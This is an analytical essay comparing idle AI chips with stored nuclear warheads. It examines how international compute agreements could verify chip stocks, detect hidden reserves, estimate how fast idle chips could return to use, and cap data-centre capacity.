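In 2023, Baker described a system that covers individual chips and has no minimum cluster size. Data-centre chips would be allowed only at factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report its location to an international body. Baker offers this to illustrate what inspectors could do with methods borrowed from nuclear arms control, and says it is "not a policy suggestion".

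If an agreement treats storage as a separate category, inspectors would also have to check that owners aren't secretly running storage sites as data centres. They would compare each building with its declared plans, look for hidden rooms and count the chips inside.

To check whether any chips had left, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. An owner who had diverted some might claim to have just shipped them, so Baker suggests that each site hold chips for a minimum period before sending them on. As with warheads, a random sample of just under 300 would probably be enough to reveal that 100 chips were missing from a declared stock of 10,000.

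Inspectors could watch the owner melt down unwanted chips, or the owner could keep them in monitored storage until they were obsolete. Such storage would be far less useful for warheads, which the United States has kept usable for decades by replacing their parts.

### The case for limiting use alone

At least two governments have written training-compute thresholds into their rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither rule limited how many chips a company could own.

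Most proposals for international agreements also put their main limit on use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which give numbers. The table converts their limits on computing speed into approximate numbers of H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs regulated above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed regulated above |
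|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and others | 10²⁵ operations | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²⁴ | 10²² | No figure | 16 chips |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips | 100 chips |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |

The proposal by Al Ramiah and others comes closest to limiting use alone. Its only number is for training runs, and it is the only one of the eight without a register of chip locations. But even this proposal would track new chips and cap their production. (A limit on computing speed needs a further definition. It could cover the speed of the chips that are running or the speed that all the chips on a site could reach together, and idle chips count only in the second case.)

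The main argument for limiting use is that the danger comes from what people do with chips. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a rough measure of how dangerous the resulting model might be, and idle chips aren't training models. They do not expect this measure to stay reliable, because better methods will produce dangerous models from smaller runs and people may do harm with existing models. That weakens the case for a training limit, but it does not make idle chips dangerous in themselves.

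If only large training runs matter, inspectors can also save money by ignoring personal computers and any data centre that could not contribute to such a run. By one estimate, more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI. But if developers can train a model across several sites, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000, and inspectors would have to monitor all 20.

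A limit on use can also be less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections within groups and very slow ones between them. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending and receiving text. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. The method would interfere with some permitted uses, such as generating video, and it might fail if developers learned to train with less communication between groups.

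Other ways of checking use are much more intrusive than counting chips. One requires the owner to record everything needed to repeat a training run, so that inspectors can rerun parts of it in a data centre both sides trust. The record includes the model, which could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. A register of serial numbers reveals much less. Limiting use is therefore less intrusive than limiting chips only when a simple physical check, such as slow cables, is enough.

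### Accounting for chip-hours

An agreement that limits how chips are used still requires information about idle chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The country with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000. To show that it did no such run that month, the country has to account for at least 439,000 hours. If cameras confirm that the 600 stored chips never left their boxes, that covers 432,000 of them. It then has to explain only about 7,000 of the 288,000 hours on its running chips. (A run could continue into the next month, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over a longer period.)

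Without a check on the stored chips, the country could account for every hour of use on the 400 running ones and still have more than enough chips in storage for a forbidden training run. A limit on training that covers only declared, running clusters would miss that run. Domestic regulators may be able to accept this gap because they can demand records and most companies obey the law, but rival governments would find it much harder to accept.

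Chips with built-in controls might eventually offer another solution. Some designs would work only with a current licence from a regulator, so a stored chip would become unusable once its licence expired, even if inspectors did not know where it was. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist tampering by a capable government. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that good designs were two to five years away, and that building new chips or refitting old ones would take more time after that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey by Baker and others, treats on-chip checks as one layer among several, alongside equipment outside the chips and information from staff.

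### How to check that chips are off

It is much easier to show that a chip is off than to show what a running chip is doing. An operator can disconnect a whole data centre from the grid and its backup supply. Inspectors can then confirm from outside that it is drawing no power and perhaps giving off no heat. Cutting the power would also shut down any other computers in the building, so Scher and Thiergart recommend housing AI chips separately from other important equipment.

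The operator can instead unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors check them in person or by camera. Scher and Thiergart point out that working chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so chips stacked on a table are obviously not in use.

An electricity meter offers a rougher check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about one megawatt, so it should draw roughly 0.4 megawatts with only 400 running. The reading would not show which 400 were on, but it would show if the owner had started the other 600.

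Inspectors also need to confirm that the chips in storage are the ones on the register. They can do this with seals, cameras and serial numbers, as they can for warhead containers. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to inspecting idle chips than to inspecting stored warheads. An unplugged chip is running no code, and its owner probably bought it from a company that sells the same model to others. As long as inspectors know where the idle chips are, they are easier to inspect than running ones, whereas stored nuclear weapons were harder to inspect than deployed ones.

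Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort if other checks fail, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But this works only while the inspectors stay, because seals and cameras can show that someone has switched the chips back on but can't prevent it.

### Finding undeclared chips

Governments could look for hidden chips by searching for the buildings that house them or by following the chips from the factory.

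Searching for buildings works well only for large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about ten megawatts and usually has rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample except four, all below ten megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government were actively hiding its chips.

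These methods also depend on the chips being in use. Idle chips draw no power and need no cooling, so electricity records and thermal images would not reveal a warehouse full of them, and from orbit it would look like any other warehouse. A country that wanted a hidden reserve could keep its chips switched off until it was ready to use them, and inspectors would lack much of their usual evidence until then.

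Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines those factories need. Monitors could count new chips at the factory, as American monitors counted Soviet mobile missiles at Votkinsk, and then follow the chips to their destinations. This method would work equally well for chips that are later switched off.

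It does not find chips that companies have already sold. To find those, investigators would need sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and informants in smuggling networks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Investigators who know who owns a chip would still have to find out where it is, but they could ask the owner.

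If these methods revealed a suspicious building, the institute's draft would allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries continue their own intelligence work and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

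A few hidden chips matter more when an agreement sets a lower training limit. Under the institute's limit of 10²⁴ operations, 100 hidden chips could reach the limit in 117 days, and a cluster that small is almost impossible to find from outside. Under the limit of 10²⁷ that Miotti, Aguirre and their colleagues propose, the same 100 chips would need about 320 years. Even 10,000 chips would need more than three years, and a cluster of roughly that size is where satellite detection starts to work well. Thousands of chips could therefore go uncounted under the higher limit, while the institute's limit requires a nearly complete count. But the higher limit also permits much larger training runs, which the institute considers too dangerous.

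Hidden chips also lose value faster than hidden warheads. Most AI chips stay in service for only a few years, so if governments track every new one, an undeclared stock cannot grow and will gradually become obsolete. But unless the restrictions on research held, more efficient training methods would let the same old chips train better models each year.

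## How quickly stored warheads and idle chips can return to use

Stored warheads and idle AI chips can both take anywhere from days to years to return to use, depending mostly on the equipment around them. A warhead needs a missile and a launcher, and a chip needs a building with power, cooling and network connections. In 2026 some American companies had chips but no electricity for them, while many Chinese data centres had power but chips that few customers wanted. A limit on powered data-centre capacity would resemble New START's limit on launchers. It would be weaker, though, because owners need most of their chips for ordinary business, can rent them out and can switch them to other work with software.

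| Question | Stored warheads | Idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a return to use take? | Days for bombers, months for submarines, years for some silos | Hours or days if installed, weeks or months if boxed, a year or more without a building |
| What else does the owner need? | A missile with room and a launcher, or a bomber | Power, cooling, networking and a building |
| Would others see it? | Probably, if the upload is large | Probably, if it needs a large new site; probably not, if the chips are in a busy one |
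| What does storage do? | Parts wear out, but the owner can replace them for decades | Newer chips overtake old ones, while better methods let old ones do more |
| Does a small excess matter? | Very little at present force levels | A great deal if the limit on training is low |

### The data centre as a launcher

New START left spare missiles uncapped because it limited launchers, and an AI agreement could likewise leave stored chips uncapped and limit data-centre capacity. The country in the previous section has 400 H100s running and 600 in a warehouse. If an agreement capped its powered data-centre capacity at half a megawatt, enough for about 500 H100s, the country could install 100 of the stored chips. It could not use the other 500 without building capacity that the agreement forbids.

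The cap would have to cover all connected capacity, including halls with no chips in them. Otherwise a country could keep an empty hall ready and fill it when it chose. New START avoided this problem by counting empty silos.

Like silos, data centres are fixed, often large and slow to build. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, says that they usually take two to three years to build in China and that the record for a prefabricated site is nine months. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that 100 megawatts were built in 12 months. Even a nine-month build would give other countries more warning than loading a submarine fleet would.

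Some chips can be installed in existing buildings. Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, describes air-cooled racks that the chip company SambaNova sells to telecom companies and others with space in older facilities. The racks are for running trained models, and the account comes from SambaNova. A cap that covered only purpose-built AI data centres would miss these racks.

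### How long a training run takes

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the H100's top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 253,000 seconds,

or about three days. (The times in the previous section are 2.5 times shorter because they assume the full 989 trillion.)

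| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which 10,000 H100s could finish in 12 days. Companies usually keep the figures for their best models secret, but Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave a rough one in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum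 LessWrong.

A reserve of 100,000 H100s could therefore match the training of any of those models in about a month, and 10,000 could do it in under ten months. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so a country that had the chips but not Anthropic's methods would probably get a weaker model from the same run. Anthropic's statement also covers only "most" of its models this year, and a reply to backslashN points out that its strongest models may have taken more compute.

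BackslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. The reply was that this depends on how much computing dangerous abilities require. Each is right about a different proposed limit. The proposals by Miotti, Aguirre and their colleagues would ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ban starts at 10²⁴, which would cover far smaller models. McCandlish now recommends that American regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure Anthropic used to support. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

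### Restarting chips and installing them

An installed but switched-off chip already has power, cooling and cables, so its owner only has to turn it on, test it and load the software, which probably takes hours or days. A boxed chip takes longer. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of its hardware and the first income from it. By late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

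The next table adds these delays to the training times for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The assumed delays are two days for a restart, three weeks or three months for installation in a finished hall, and a year for a new site.

| State of the chips at the start | Days to finish with 100,000 H100s | Days to finish with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Running other work | 29 | 293 |
| Installed but off | 31 | 295 |
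| Boxed, fast installation | 50 | 314 |
| Boxed, slow installation | 119 | 383 |
| Boxed, no building | 394 | 658 |

Storing chips in boxes increases the time needed to finish a training run by a much larger proportion for a large reserve than for a small one. Slow installation roughly quadruples the time to finish the run with 100,000 H100s, but adds less than a third with 10,000, because training takes much longer on fewer chips. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, which 100,000 chips finish in seven hours, nearly all the warning time has to come from installation.

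Switching idle chips off in place would add only a couple of days of warning. An agreement could provide more by requiring owners to remove the chips from their racks and store them away from any powered hall. START I similarly kept most spare missiles 100 kilometres from their launchers and required new platforms for some downloaded missiles.

CoreWeave's figures come from a specialist working openly in finished buildings. A government installing 100,000 chips in secret would probably need longer, though it might prepare the racks and cables in advance. In the fast case, the whole process takes 50 days, which would fit between two of the 90-day updates to the draft treaty's chip register. Inspectors would need the draft's other measures, such as seals and cameras, to notice the installation in time.

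### American chips waiting for power

Large numbers of AI chips are not yet running, mostly because companies buy them faster than they can build places to use them. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. The gap of four to eight million comes from assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use, not from counting chips in warehouses. Many of these chips were probably in transit or being installed.

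Amazon is a more direct example. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report on internal Amazon emails. The company expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each month afterwards. Some of its American sites did not have enough power to run them, so it put racks in warehouses. 华尔街见闻's *连亚马逊云都“缺电”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the sites had room for more racks. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks near their destination "best business practice".

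The emails give the value of the deliveries but not how much of the equipment was waiting for power. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $5 billion would have bought 160,000 H100s. The August delivery was one company's purchases for one month. If half of it was waiting for power, and the newer racks offer at least as much computing per dollar as H100s, that half could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 37 days once installed.

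The shortage of power may last. According to a Bloomberg column summarised in 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, companies own nearly $350 billion of AI assets that they have not yet brought into service, though this figure may include much besides chips. Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028 American developers will lack about a third of the power that its forecast of chip sales would require. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centres, agrees that some projects are late but says that others have exaggerated the problem.

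The American government keeps its reserve of warheads as a deliberate hedge and may never use it, whereas Amazon loses money every day its racks are off. The stock of idle chips may stay large because new ones keep arriving, but each chip should spend only months or a few years in it. The starting date of an AI agreement therefore matters, because a limit on running chips that took effect while millions were waiting for power would turn them into a lasting reserve.

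### Chinese data centres waiting for customers

China has more than 500 AI computing centres in use. According to 虎嗅's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a government research institute estimated that they could have supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on H100s. The 2.4 billion unused hours would have been enough for 34 such runs if they had all been on H100s in clusters of the right size.

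郭 writes that data centres with Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips run at close to full capacity, while most of those with lesser brands sit idle. Many customers avoid the lesser brands because their own software would need extensive changes. Much of the spare capacity is also in the west of the country, too far from the eastern cities for work that needs an instant response. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Amanda Liang, 2026) likewise finds advanced chips scarce and lower-tier ones underused. At a conference in Shanghai in November, the manager of a local network company said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

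Low utilisation does not always mean idle chips. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five things that Chinese sources measure as utilisation: how many racks hold equipment, how much of the equipment is on, how heavily the chips are working, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the capacity customers pay for. A Tencent manager's widely repeated figure of under 30 percent mostly reflects the third. According to 虎嗅's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), he multiplied an average efficiency of 0.6 by an average load of 0.5. A treaty that counted active chips would include a chip at half load, because it is running.

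Everlyn and colleagues call the idea that "China is empty" a lazy assumption and note that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own estimate is over 24 gigawatts. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that China has a good deal of powered space with poor chips or none. One new hall in the west had room for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but less than 20 percent of its racks were full.

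China has powered capacity without chips, like empty launchers, while the United States has chips without powered capacity, like missiles without launchers. A limit on chips would constrain China less than a limit on powered capacity would, and the reverse is true for the United States. The two governments would therefore probably disagree about which to count, and about whether to include each side's unfinished buildings.

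Export controls have also left some chips in storage. Epoch AI's production estimates allow for stock that chip companies could not sell because of the controls. Because sellers hold this stock, it is not evidence that a buyer stockpiled chips before the controls took effect.

### Where the comparison with launchers fails

Companies routinely rent data centres over the internet, which countries cannot do with missile silos. The customer gets a cluster that already works, so renting avoids the delay of installation. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis that belongs to its competitor xAI and has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad because they cannot get enough advanced chips at home, and 虎嗅 reports that they have invested heavily in data centres in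 Southeast Asia. If an agreement counted only the capacity on each party's territory, a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia would not count against China.

Owners can also spread a run over many places, whereas a missile has to be in one launcher. Fortune (2025) describes a research note on "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices, universities and data centres. Such a network can be slower than a single cluster, but it copes better when some machines fail. According to the note, the number of chips already linked in this way could not be determined. Home computers are unlikely to train a leading model soon. A more realistic concern is a dozen medium-sized data centres, each of which might be too small for a cap to apply.

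The hardest problem for a cap is that the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An operator can use a data centre to answer users' questions in the morning and start training a model there in the afternoon, without any change visible to a satellite. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell the two apart, even from readings of the chips' power use, if a government was trying to disguise its work. New START dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting each side convert bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting work on a rough equivalent, chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

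Civilian use limits how low a cap could go. To make a run of 10²⁶ operations take at least a year, an agreement would have to hold a country to about 8,000 running H100s, or eight megawatts. By Everlyn and colleagues' count, which includes ordinary computing, China's data centres have over 24 gigawatts and America's will have about 56 by the end of 2026. A 100-megawatt site that could finish the run in 29 days would use 0.4 percent of the Chinese total. New START could set its limit on launchers close to the number each side wanted to deploy because strategic launchers have almost no other purpose. Any data-centre cap that governments would accept might slow the growth of a country's total computing stock, but it could not prevent a single large run.

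The amount of computing power in a building can change. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, suggests that companies short of power replace the older chips in their existing data centres with more efficient ones. Under a cap on megawatts, every owner would have a reason to do this. Similarly, after the 1972 agreement froze missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile. Counting chips can also miss increases in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent, to 800,000, but their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An agreement would have to measure computing power in a unit such as the H100-equivalent, and lower any cap on electrical power as chips improved.

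### What an old reserve is worth

A stored warhead has the same explosive power after 30 years if its tritium and other parts are replaced as needed. A stored chip stays as fast as on the day it was made, but over time one effect raises its value and another lowers it.

A reserve of idle chips becomes less competitive as newer chips are released. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after three years the same money buys 2.2 times as much computing power. The world's stock of computing power also roughly tripled in 2025. If that continued for three years, a fixed reserve's share of the world's computing power would fall to about a 27th of what it was.

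Old chips can still hold market value, however. 郭 reports that some high-end chips in China have been valued at 70 percent of their original price after five years, and 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, still earns a good rent. Both reflect the shortage of computing power that is ready to use. An old chip in a powered hall is valuable partly because of the hall, so these prices are little guide to the value of a chip in a warehouse.

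Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let old chips do more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about sixfold each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. The table applies both rates to a reserve of 10,000 H100s and a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

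| Years in storage | Training time if methods improve threefold a year | Training time if they improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 293 days | 293 days |
| 1 | 98 days | 49 days |
| 2 | 33 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 11 days | 1.4 days |

These times may be too short for a small reserve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work well only in very large runs. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves almost no computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes one of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Better methods may therefore lose some of their benefit as they reduce the size of the run needed. The owner of the reserve would also have to learn the new methods, which companies often keep secret.

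Whether an old reserve is a threat depends on the agreement's purpose. Two governments that mainly want to stop each other from getting ahead can worry less about old chips every year. But if they want to stop anyone from building a model above a certain level of ability, the same chips become more dangerous every year, unless restrictions on research stop methods from improving. Stored warheads don't become more dangerous over time in this way.

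### How large a hidden stock has to be

Ten thousand H100s are about 0.05 percent of the computing power that companies had sold by the end of 2025. They could match the training of most of Anthropic's 2026 models in less than ten months. The same percentage of the American nuclear stockpile is fewer than two warheads, too few to affect the military balance.

Other countries would have a fair chance of noticing 10,000 chips in a new, separate building, since satellite detection becomes reliable at about that size. But finding the building would not necessarily tell them what it held. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, built from satellite images, permits and company documents, accounts for only 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for the biggest sites, so a thorough search would find more. If the owner instead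 restarted 10,000 chips inside a site the size of Colossus 1, power use there would rise by about 3 percent, which an outside observer could easily mistake for a temporary increase in workload.

A violation discovered late is also harder to reverse with chips. If inspectors find 50 extra warheads on missiles, the owner can remove them. Inspectors can shut down a hidden cluster after it has finished training, but the owner may already have copied the model to computers elsewhere. To stop a training run of 10²⁶ operations before it finishes, they would have to find 100,000 hidden H100s within 29 days of its start. If the run used 10,000, they would have most of a year.
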